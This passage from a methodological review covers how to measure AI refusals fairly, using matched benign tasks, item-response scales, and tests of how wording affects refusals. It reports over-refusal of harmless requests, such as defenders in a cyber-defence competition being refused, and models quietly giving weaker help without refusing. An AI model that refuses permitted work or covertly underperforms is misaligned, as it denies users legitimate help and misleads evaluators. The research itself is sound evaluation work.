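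To separate difficulty from task type, researchers need easy and hard versions of each type. AgentHarm offers a partial model. Each of its 110 basic tasks has a detailed version and an open-ended version that leaves out some details, and each version comes with and without a hint naming the first tool to call, making 440 tasks in total. The hint makes a task easier without changing its aim, so a difference in refusals between hinted and unhinted versions would suggest that difficulty is the cause. Comparing detailed and open-ended versions isolates difficulty less well, because a vaguer request may also seem less dangerous.

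### Building a benign difficulty bank

Researchers could build a benign difficulty bank like this:

1. List what each harmful task requires, including its steps, tools, background knowledge and length of output.
2. Write harmless tasks with the same requirements. For a fraud task that involves writing personalised emails to a list of people, a harmless counterpart could be writing thank-you notes to a charity's donors.
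3. Measure each task's difficulty in several ways, such as how long a specialist takes, how many steps and tools it needs, and how often a range of reference models complete it.
4. Remove tasks that the reference models refuse or that a provider's filter blocks.
5. Fit a statistical scale that puts the tasks from all domains in one order of difficulty.
6. Choose the same number of tasks at each level of difficulty in each domain.
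7. Run the system under test on these tasks with the same tools, time limit and access path as on the harmful ones.

The difficulty measures in the third step can disagree. A model may write in seconds a script that takes a programmer an hour, but fail to read a graph that a biologist understands at a glance. If researchers match domains by human time, a model's benign completion rate may still differ a lot between them because its skills are uneven. If they match by the success of reference models, similar models will do about equally well in both domains, leaving less to correct. But researchers would need to match the harmful tasks on the same measure, and they can't tell how hard a task is from reference models that refuse it.

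Matching harmful tasks to benign ones by difficulty is therefore the weakest part of the method. Researchers usually have to infer a harmful task's difficulty from its steps, its tools and the judgement of specialists. A developer could check the match more directly with a version of the model that was never trained to refuse.

A simpler approach is to keep only tasks that every model can do. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in the unrelated benchmark also called *RefusalBench*. For one of its two test sets, they drew the 100 starting questions from a pool that every leading model they tested had answered correctly. They then altered the questions or the accompanying documents, mostly so that a model should decline to answer. Because the models had answered the originals correctly, Muhamed and colleagues attribute failures on the altered versions to the alterations.

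This screening works for short factual questions. It is less suitable for harm domains, where the most worrying tasks may be close to the limit of what a model can do and a bank of easy tasks would overestimate its ability. The screening also has to be repeated when a weaker model is added to the comparison.

### Putting tasks on one scale

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is the simplest scale for this purpose. It gives each AI model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $b_j$. The probability that the model completes the task is

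$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of success is 50%. The probability is 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% when it is one unit lower. Researchers run several AI models on all the tasks and find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If researchers fit separate scales for biology and cybersecurity, a difficulty of 1 may represent different levels of difficulty on each. They can align the scales using anchor items, which are tasks that appear in both banks. These could be general tasks such as sorting a table or summarising a plain document. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.4 on the biology scale and 0.3 on the cybersecurity scale. Subtracting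 0.7 from every cybersecurity difficulty aligns the two scales, so a cybersecurity task originally rated 1.2 is as difficult as a biology task rated 0.5.

Anchors have to be equally hard in both settings, and bank tasks should be equally hard for all models of the same ability. When a task is harder for one group than for another at equal ability, psychologists call this differential item functioning. It can be tested by adding a term to the Rasch model:

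$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m - b_j - \delta_j\, g_m$$

Here $g_m$ is 1 for models in one group and 0 for the others, and $\delta_j$ is the extra difficulty for that group. If $\delta_j$ is 1 and the other models complete a task half the time, models of the same ability in that group complete it only 27% of the time.

Some of the models tested on a benign bank might run behind a provider's biology filter. If the filter blocks a task about a harmless bacterium, that task could be much harder for them than for other models of equal ability. Researchers should then remove the task, since it measures the filter as well as skill.

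This check misses a filter that blocks tasks throughout the biology bank, because the filter lowers the estimated ability of every model behind it and no single task stands out. Anchors from outside biology would show that these models do worse on biology tasks in general, but not whether the cause is the filter or a real lack of skill. Researchers have to look at the responses to determine the cause.

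The Rasch model also assumes that every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply. Data from safety benchmarks contradict this. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, and the assumption failed on all eight. They used a model with a second number for each item, its discrimination $a_j$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

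Spagliardi and colleagues chose the same model for the same reason.

Discrimination matters for matching because two tasks can be equally hard for one model and unequally hard for another. Suppose two tasks both have a difficulty of 0 but have discriminations of 0.5 and 2. A model with ability 0 completes each half the time, but a model with ability 1 completes the first 62% of the time and the second 88%. So tasks with the same $b_j$ aren't necessarily a fair match, and researchers should compare predicted success rates at the ability of the system they want to test.

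The difficulty values in these two studies can't serve as a ready-made bank, because they measure how hard it is for a model to respond *safely*. On most of the harmful-request benchmarks, success means refusing. An item is "difficult" if even quite safe models respond to it unsafely, whether or not the task requires any skill.

The same caution applies to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* dataset. It contains the individual responses of 26 older models to 300 prompts, which is the format these methods need, but success means answering the benign prompts that look sensitive and refusing the toxic ones.

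Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on a set of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Strict models are therefore likely to refuse some tasks in a benign bank if those tasks resemble dangerous ones, and their scores would then underestimate their ability.

Their work also shows how unreliable item scales can be when few models supply the data. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. With an ordinary fit, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. When the researchers added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, the items kept 68% and 76%. A bank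 tested on only ten models would probably need such assumptions even more, or would have to use the simpler Rasch model.

Once the scale exists, researchers have to choose tasks from it. Tasks that a model completes about half the time are the most informative, because a task that it always or never completes reveals little about its exact ability. But picking only these could leave gaps at the easy or hard end. One method that Spagliardi and colleagues tried divides the items into four groups by difficulty and takes one from each group in turn. Doing this separately for biology and cybersecurity, with the same difficulty limits for both, would produce two banks that cover similar ranges of difficulty.

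### Correcting a completion rate

Suppose an agent completes 40% of harmful biology tasks and 60% of harmful cybersecurity tasks. It seems more cautious about biology. But on benign tasks of equal difficulty, it completes 50% in biology and 90% in cybersecurity.

To complete a harmful task, the agent has to be both willing and able. Let $H$ be the share of harmful tasks it completes, $B$ the share of benign tasks it completes, and $w$ its willingness, meaning the share of harmful tasks that it would genuinely attempt. If $B$ is a good estimate of its ability on the harmful tasks, then

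$$H = w \times B, \qquad w = \frac{H}{B}$$

| Invented example | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks completed | 40% | 60% |
| Benign tasks completed | 50% | 90% |
| Implied willingness | 80% | 67% |

The order reverses. The agent is more willing to help with harmful biology tasks, but it completes fewer of them because it is worse at biology.

The calculation assumes that willingness and ability are independent, meaning that the agent is equally likely to refuse tasks it can and can't do. Without this assumption, the ratio measures willingness only on tasks the agent can do. Out of 100 biology tasks, the agent can do 50 and completes 40. Its willingness to do the other 50 is unknown, so its overall willingness could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. In cybersecurity, where only ten tasks are beyond its ability, the range is 60% to 70%, so overall willingness could be higher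 in either domain.

Independence fails if harder requests draw more refusals, for example because they are longer or more detailed. Suppose half the tasks in each domain are easy and half are hard, and the agent is willing to do 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones in both domains. It is able to do 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones in biology, and 100% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones in cybersecurity. Its benign completion rates are again 50% in biology and 90% in cybersecurity, and it completes 41% of the harmful biology tasks and 65% of the harmful cybersecurity tasks. Dividing the harmful rate by the benign rate gives an implied willingness of 82% in biology and 72% in cybersecurity, although the agent treats the domains identically. The biology figure is higher because most of the biology tasks the agent can do are easy ones, which it rarely refuses.

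Applying the correction separately at each difficulty level fixes this. For easy tasks, the corrected ratios are 72/80 in biology and 90/100 in cybersecurity, both 90%. For hard tasks, both ratios are 50%. The main reason to choose tasks at the same difficulty levels in every domain is that this comparison requires tasks at each level in both domains. A single overall correction only requires each domain's bank to match that domain's harmful tasks.

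Over-refusal of the benign tasks also distorts the comparison, because it makes $B$ too low and the implied willingness too high. In the first example, suppose the agent refused 20% of the benign biology tasks and completed 62.5% of the rest, which gives the same 50% overall. Its willingness on the harmful biology tasks is then 40/62.5, or 64%. This is lower than the 67% in cybersecurity, so over-refusal in one domain is enough to reverse the order again.

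Ratios also need a lot of data. With 100 tasks in each of the four groups, and assuming independent results, the 95% confidence interval for willingness in biology is roughly 55% to 105%. Distinguishing the 13-point difference between the domains from chance would take about 420 tasks per group. Estimates for very hard domains are even less precise, because dividing by a small completion rate magnifies every error.

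### AgentHarm's benign twins

AgentHarm is an early example of a benchmark with a benign set for measuring ability. It has 110 basic harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and each task needs between two and eight tools. The tools are simulated, so an agent can "send" an email or "search" the web without affecting anyone. Most of the grading uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, and an agent gets some credit for completing part of a task.

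Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote every harmful task as a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to obtain a forged passport became a request to report a lost passport to a consulate. On the benign tasks they didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.0% and GPT-4o scored 89.9%. Other models did much worse, and Llama-3.1 405B scored only 38.6%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy. Current agents might well complete nearly all of them, so a new bank would need harder tasks to be useful.

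Later results show how much ability can affect a ranking. The *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard, from the HAL team at Princeton, ranks six models by their score on harmful tasks, where lower is better. The fourth column in this table is that score divided by the benign score.

| Model | Harmful score | Benign score | Ratio | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 7.5% | 27.0% | 28% | 80.1% |
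| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.6% | 75.4% | 15% | 88.1% |
| o1 | 13.9% | 78.0% | 18% | 75.6% |
| o1-mini | 15.0% | 59.6% | 25% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 82.7% | 56% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.0% | 74.1% | 82% | 16.5% |

Llama has the best score on the leaderboard but falls to fourth place after the correction, because it couldn't do most of the benign tasks either. Claude moves to first place, and it also refused the largest share of harmful tasks. Each model had only one run, so small differences mean little.

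Llama refused more often than OpenAI's o1, yet Llama's ratio is higher. o1 scored 54.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 81.2% on the benign tasks it accepted. It may have found the harmful tasks harder, or it may have given weaker help without openly refusing. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4o, which sometimes responded to a request for an insulting message by writing a respectful one. A grader would record this as a failed attempt, although the model was able to write the insult.

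Comparing a model's scores on accepted harmful tasks and benign tasks helps check the correction. If the two sets are equally hard and independence holds, the scores should be about the same. GPT-4o fits this pattern in AgentHarm's original results, with 90.1% on the harmful tasks it accepted and 89.9% on benign ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.0% and 82.0%, perhaps because it accepted mainly the easier harmful tasks. But it refused 85.2% of the harmful tasks, so the 91.0% comes from a small remainder, and the equivalent figure on a separate set of unpublished tasks was only 37.4%. Gemini 1.0 Pro differed in the other direction, with 29.3% on the harmful tasks it accepted and 39.7% on benign ones.

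AgentHarm wrote its twins to avoid refusals, so it removed alarming details along with the harm. Some twins replace a dark-web search tool with an ordinary search engine. Because few models refuse them, the twins are a good baseline for ability, but they are a poor test of how a model responds to harm alone. If a model refuses a harmful task and accepts its twin, the reason could be the harm, the alarming words or the suspicious tool.

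### Using each twin as a check

Researchers can check ability one task at a time instead of dividing one average by another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pairs each risky task with a benign "capability twin". If an agent fails the twin, the benchmark excludes the pair, whatever the agent did on the risky task. An agent therefore gets no credit for safety on a task it may not have been able to do.

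The benchmark also specifies in advance whether each risky task has a permitted solution, so a task isn't counted as impossible just because a weak agent fails it. Some twins supply a permission or resource that the risky task lacks, and the benchmark records this as part of the difference between the two.

Exclusion makes weaker assumptions than division, because it doesn't treat willingness and ability as independent. But it changes which tasks are in the comparison. If an agent is good at cybersecurity and bad at biology, most of the cybersecurity pairs remain but only the easiest biology ones do. To compare the domains fairly, researchers would still need to match the remaining pairs by difficulty.

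Exclusion can also hide caution, since an agent may fail a benign twin by refusing it. *V³AST-Bench* doesn't distinguish these refusals from a lack of ability. Suppose an agent refuses 40% of the benign twins in biology and all of their harmful partners. It also refuses 70% of the other harmful biology tasks. Its refusal rate on harmful biology tasks is 82% overall but 70% after exclusion, because exclusion removes the pairs where it was most cautious. A tester should record why each twin failed and report refused twins separately.

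*AgentBoundary* (2026) uses two kinds of benign task to distinguish lack of skill from over-refusal. Its tasks come in families of four that share the same tools and workflow. The "easy-benign" task in each family is harmless and looks harmless, so it tests ability. The "hard-benign" task looks suspicious but includes a fact that makes the action acceptable, such as the owner's permission or a note that the data are synthetic. "Hard" refers to judging whether the action is allowed, since the work itself is similar. An agent that fails the easy-benign task probably lacks the skill, while one that completes it but refuses the hard-benign task is over-refusing.

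## How much do wording, style and alarming words change refusals?

A model may answer one harmless request and refuse another that asks for the same thing in different words. The cause may be a surface cue, such as "kill" in a question about closing a computer program, or a stated purpose, such as the user's claim to be a security researcher. It may also be style, which includes length, formality, dialect, technical vocabulary and language. All of these vary between harm domains. For example, security staff write about exploits, and biologists write about pathogens.

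### How training links wording to refusal

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This rewards the model for recognising harmful requests, but doesn't specify which features it should use. If "kill" appears mostly in harmful examples, a model that refuses whenever the word appears will do well in training but will also refuse harmless requests that contain it.

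Even neutral phrases can come to trigger refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the innocuous wording that remains when explicitly harmful words are removed from harmful training requests. Training had paired this wording with refusals. In the models' internal representations, benign requests that the models refused were closer to this wording than benign requests that they answered were.

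*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides more direct evidence by training five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests, each with a different keyword ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). In each version's training data, the roughly 51 responses to requests containing its keyword included an explicit refusal, while the others only gave reasons. After training, each version answered fewer harmless questions containing its keyword, and its answers to other questions barely changed. Since all five versions were trained on the same requests, the difference must come from which responses included explicit refusals.

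Training data can be lopsided in style too. Xie and colleagues note that every unsafe prompt in AdvBench, an earlier benchmark, is a command. A model trained on similar data may respond less predictably to questions, slang or other languages. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may also have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make false ones.

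### Alarming words in harmless questions

*XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, historical events and private details of fictional characters. Small edits turn the safe questions into 200 unsafe ones. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) becomes one about how to kill a person.

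In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to particular words.

Some refusals seem to come more from an overly broad rule about violence than from a misread word. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, although it mostly recognised the context. For example, it declined to explain how to kill someone in a video game because it would not give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life".

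Recent models answer nearly all of the safe XSTest questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports new runs on six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of these questions, counting only cases where two judges agreed. On FalseReject, a newer set of benign prompts, the range was 15.2% to 45.2%. XSTest is now too easy to separate current models, but they still refuse many benign prompts that sound alarming.

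*OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), is much larger, with 80,000 benign prompts in ten categories such as violence, privacy and deception. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests per category and turn each into five safe prompts that a model might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of a group of large, recent models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

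In the original results, refusal rates on the hard subset ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the 32 models.

Choosing prompts because models refused them raises those models' measured refusal rates, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. It may also concentrate labelling mistakes. In a worked example, Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be toxic. That would be 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard subset, and these are the prompts that careful models are most likely to refuse. Some apparent over-refusal on the hard subset may therefore be correct.

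Filters also block some of these prompts. In the 2026 runs, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the hard prompts sent to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal.

### What a single word can do

XSTest and OR-Bench show that models refuse some alarming but harmless prompts, but not how much any one word contributes. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) changed one word at a time in prompts for eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They sent most versions of a prompt ten times and compared the refusal rates.

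First, they took 130 prompts that all eight models had sometimes answered and added to the end of each a word that names a harm but has no role in the request. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In another test, they added sexual terms, slurs and similar words to 20 ordinary harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. That model's refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. But in 98.6% of these refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request, so this test changed what the user seemed to want as well as how the prompt sounded.

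Replacing one word with a synonym comes closer to changing only the wording. Zhang and colleagues took benign OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and swapped the word that seemed to drive the refusal for a less alarming synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, while swapping an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

Many of the swaps also changed the meaning. One independent AI judge rated 61% of the edited prompts as the same request as the original, and another rated 79% as the same. On edits that passed both judges, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. This range is the better estimate of the effect of wording, although no people checked the meanings.

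To score words in bulk, Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of a harm word and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt $p$ and pair $w$, they subtracted the model's internal state with the neutral word from its state with the harm word, just before it began to answer. The difference $D_{pw}$ splits into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

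Here $\mu$ is the part that all prompts and words share, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word, and $I_{pw}$ is what remains for each combination of prompt and word. The size of $\mu$ shows that different harm words push the model's state in a similar direction. Adding half of $\mu$ to Qwen3.5-4B's state raised refusals of 256 benign prompts by about 6 points, which suggests that this direction helps cause refusals.

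They then scored 71,583 words by how far each moved the state in this direction. For 40 test words on new prompts, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the change in refusals. In the other seven models, each with its own scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

The scores also depended on the surrounding prompt. For Qwen3.5-4B, "hack" scored higher than 99% of words when added to benign prompts the model tended to refuse, but higher than only 49% when added to ordinary benign prompts. Models also ranked words differently. A benchmark designer therefore can't make biology and hacking prompts equally alarming just by counting words from a fixed list. It is unknown how the results apply to larger, closed models or to other languages.

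### Style, length and format

Xie and colleagues rewrote SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful instructions in 20 ways. Six change the writing style, five translate the instructions, and nine use persuasion or encoded text. This table shows how some of the style changes and translations affected eight models from 2024 or earlier. A positive number means a model helped more often.

| Rewrite | Change in compliance, in points |
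|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 to +14 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| French | −1 to +8 |
| Simplified Chinese | −3 to +15 |

Only technical terms changed compliance in the same direction in all eight models. If that still holds, a domain with technical prompts could look more permissive than one with everyday prompts, unless the technical words are alarming. The test used only harmful instructions, so it doesn't show how style affects refusals of benign ones.

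In Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, compliance rose sharply in some models and fell sharply in others. The models whose compliance fell struggled with these languages, and their failed answers counted as refusals. GPT-4o's compliance stayed within 4 points of its English result in all five translations.

There is less evidence on the effect of length. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate the environments in which AI agents act. Claude Opus 5 refused 72.6% of items whose history went back more than 40 turns, compared with 40.7% of the others. For the newer Opus 5.5, the rates were nearly equal, at 42.4% and 39.0%. Almost all the refusals were provider blocks that cited cyber content. A longer history contains more text that could set off a filter, but it may also contain different material, so length isn't necessarily the cause.

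Question format also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that two small open models processed multiple-choice and open-ended questions differently, and the pattern was the same in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### Attack vocabulary in defensive work

People who defend computer systems have to use the same vocabulary as attackers. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 prompts, all from defenders at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned event where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The refusal rate was 12.2% overall, 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B.

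Prompts with at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The two groups contain different, unmatched requests that students wrote, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as "semantically equivalent".

The type of task varied along with the words. Models refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (setting up a system to resist attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

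Task and vocabulary are even harder to separate because the study assigned each prompt to a task by its keywords. The word "exploit", for example, is both attack vocabulary and a keyword for vulnerability assessment. When a prompt matched several tasks, the study used the first match on a fixed list, and log analysis came last. A request to find malware in a log would therefore count as malware analysis. Since log analysis received only prompts without words like "malware", "breach" or "exploit", its zero refusals may reflect the task, the wording or both.

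But attack words can't account for most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained one of the 11 words, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were responses to other prompts. System hardening had the highest refusal rate even though its keywords, such as "harden" and "lock down", don't sound dangerous.

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals statistically. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the predictor scores a refused prompt higher than an answered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using attack words and claims of authorisation together gave an AUC of only 0.572. Using embeddings, which represent the whole prompt as a list of numbers, gave 0.827. Embeddings capture both topic and phrasing, so this result doesn't show which matters. The results conflict with *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell,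 2026), a summary of the study that calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data.

Some of the refusals may not be real refusals. The study detected them by matching phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about protecting a system. In a check of 200 responses, the phrase matcher labelled 50% as refusals and human reviewers labelled 35%. The matcher and reviewers agreed on 80% of responses, so about 35 of the 100 responses the matcher flagged were not refusals by the reviewers' judgement. Answers about attacks may contain these phrases more often, which would exaggerate the effect of attack words. The 12.2% also includes deflections and vague advice, although Campbell's summary calls it the rate of "outright refusal".

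### Does it help to state a purpose?

In the competition data, prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. Those that also contained an attack word had the highest refusal rate, 50.0%, but the published figures imply there were only about ten of them.

Students may have mentioned their role mainly when a request sounded suspicious, so Campbell and colleagues also had a language model remove the claims. The refusal rate then fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the appendix describes rewriting *refused* prompts. If they resent only those, the rate could only fall, even with unchanged prompts, because models sometimes answer on a second attempt. A fair test would also resend the original prompts without edits, and would include prompts that the models had answered.

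The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment that used the same 100 items with and without a stated purpose. Each item asked a model to turn a harmful request and its context into a safe paraphrase of the same length and technical level. Averaged over three runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often when "for AI safety research" was added. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave incomplete or poor output, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. The experiment tested only one phrase and one unusual task, in which the input contained harmful text.

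Other tests also provide little evidence that stating a purpose reduces refusals. In Weidener and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7's refusals of benign biology prompts rose from 91.7% to 100% when the system prompt vouched for the user, although the confidence intervals overlap and a filter probably produced the refusals. Zhang and colleagues added 24 words that suggested purposes such as education, professional work or authorised testing. No group of words clearly lowered refusals, and those about containment raised them by 7.5 points.

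### Crossing harm with wording

A two-by-two design can separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of alarming words. Researchers write four versions of each request: benign and plain, benign and alarming, harmful and plain, and harmful and alarming. Here are invented refusal rates for such a test:

| | Plain wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Benign request | 5% | 35% |
| Harmful request | 80% | 90% |

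Let $r_{hw}$ be the refusal rate, where $h$ is 1 for harmful requests and $w$ is 1 for alarming wording. The average effects of harm and wording are then

$$\text{harm} = \frac{(r_{10}-r_{00})+(r_{11}-r_{01})}{2} = \frac{75+55}{2} = 65$$

$$\text{wording} = \frac{(r_{01}-r_{00})+(r_{11}-r_{10})}{2} = \frac{30+10}{2} = 20$$

The interaction measures how much the effect of harm depends on the wording:

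$$(r_{11}-r_{01})-(r_{10}-r_{00}) = 55-75 = -20$$

The model is worse at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones when both sound dangerous. Harmful content raises refusals by 75 points when the wording is plain but by only 55 when it is alarming.

XSTest's paired questions usually keep the same alarming word, so they measure the effect of harm but not of the word. Measuring the effect of "kill" would also require asking how to *stop* a Python process. Another limitation is that Llama 2 fully or partly refused all 200 unsafe questions, so alarming words could not have raised its refusal rate on them. A two-by-two test on open models in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that harm affected refusals much more than alarming words did.

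Harmful prompts without alarming words are the hardest to write. Zhang and colleagues could not reword about a quarter of the harmful prompts they tried, because every substitute either changed the meaning or still named a harm. If this happens more often in one domain than in others, the remaining prompts may no longer be comparable across domains.

Without all four versions, a domain whose ordinary vocabulary sounds dangerous can look stricter than it is. Suppose a model's refusal rates in both cybersecurity and fraud match the table above, so the domain itself has no effect. Suppose also that, among both benign and harmful requests, alarming words appear in 80% of the cybersecurity prompts and 20% of the fraud prompts.

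| Invented example | Cybersecurity | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused | 29% | 11% |
| Harmful requests refused | 88% | 82% |
| Difference | 59 points | 71 points |

The model seems stricter in cybersecurity on both harmful and benign requests, and 12 points less responsive to harm. Comparing harmful and benign prompts within each domain doesn't remove this error, because alarming words raise refusals of benign requests more than refusals of harmful ones. The difference between harmful and benign refusal rates would be the same in both domains only if alarming words raised both rates equally or if both domains had the same mix of wording.

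### When wording is evidence

One objection is that wording *should* affect refusals. People who plan harm may use words that others rarely use, and a model has little other evidence of intent. If a word is evidence of a harmful purpose, removing its effect would make the model worse at deciding what to refuse.

How much a word reveals depends on who else uses it. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and a certain word appears in 60% of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a request with this word is harmful is

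$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{word}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times u}$$

where $u$ is the share of benign requests that contain the word. If $u$ is 2%, as it might be in everyday conversation, the probability is 23%. If $u$ is 40%, as it might be among security staff, the probability is only 1.5%. A model that reacts equally strongly in both settings is using the word badly, even though the word is some evidence in each.

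The same reasoning applies to stated purposes. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so a model may reasonably ignore the claim. It makes sense for the model to become more suspicious only if people with harmful aims make such claims more often than honest users do, and the experiments above didn't measure that.

Whether to control a cue depends on the research question. To find out whether the domain itself changes refusals, researchers should control any wording they can change without changing what is being requested. They should not control for the name of a dangerous toxin if replacing it with the name of a harmless protein would make the request safe, because the name is then part of the harm.

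A measure of what users experience should also reflect natural wording. Biologists can't avoid the word "pathogen", and a refusal caused by that word is as inconvenient as any other. The four refusal rates from a two-by-two test can show both what users experience and whether the domain itself affects refusals. In the invented example, weighting the rates by each domain's natural wording shows that users would have 29% of benign requests refused in cybersecurity and 11% in fraud. Weighting plain and alarming wording equally gives 20% in both, because the domain has no effect of its own.

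## How is a matched pair of prompts built and checked?

A matched pair can separate the effect of harm from the effect of wording only if its prompts differ in harm and in as little else as possible. Such prompts are hard to write because an edit that makes a request more harmful usually also changes its difficulty, phrasing or task type.

In earlier language-processing research, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people rewrite film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did worse on the rewritten ones, which suggests that they had partly relied on words that merely tend to occur in positive or negative reviews. Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries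 via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts made small edits to items from ten existing datasets, usually to change the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A matched pair for refusals is a contrast set in which the edit changes the right response from helping to declining.

### What pairing removes

Let $d_i$ be the refusal probability for the harmful prompt in pair $i$ minus the probability for its benign partner. It has two parts:

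$$d_i = \eta_i + \lambda_i$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the effect of the added harm, and $\lambda_i$, the leak, is the effect of everything else that the edit changed. Features that both prompts share cancel out, as long as their effects simply add to the effect of harm. (Alarming words in both prompts can still shrink the difference, as the two-by-two example showed.)

Leaks that vary at random are a minor problem, because some raise refusals, others lower them, and they average out over many pairs. Leaks that always shift refusals in the same direction bias the result no matter how many pairs the benchmark has. For example, if every benign prompt is a question, every harmful one is a command, and a model refuses commands eight percentage points more often than questions, the measured effect of harm will be eight points too large.

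### Four kinds of edit

Researchers can make a request harmful by changing its target, the requested act, the stated purpose or the context.

| Edit | Example | What stays fixed | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Finding the phone number of a library or of a private person | The act and the sentence form | The target's name may be a surface cue, and the model may know less about one target |
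| Requested act | Explaining an election result or writing propaganda about it | The topic and the names | Task type, difficulty, and question or command form |
| Purpose | Summarising someone's public posts to prepare for a meeting or to harass them | The work itself | An openly stated bad motive is unusually blatant, and nobody can verify a good one |
| Context | Resetting a password when a file shows that the account is, or isn't, the user's | The sentence that makes the request | Length, and the model's ability to find and understand the deciding fact |

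XSTest mostly changes the target of the action, for example from a Python process to a person. AgentHarm's benign versions change the action itself and remove alarming details at the same time.

Purpose edits are the best at keeping difficulty constant, because one answer would satisfy both prompts. But that answer is also equally dangerous in both cases, so the test measures only how a model treats stated motives. Context edits are useful for agents, which often find the deciding fact in a file or on a web page. If an agent never opens the file, the two tasks are identical to it, and its carelessness will look like unresponsiveness to harm.

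### Why pairs stay within one domain

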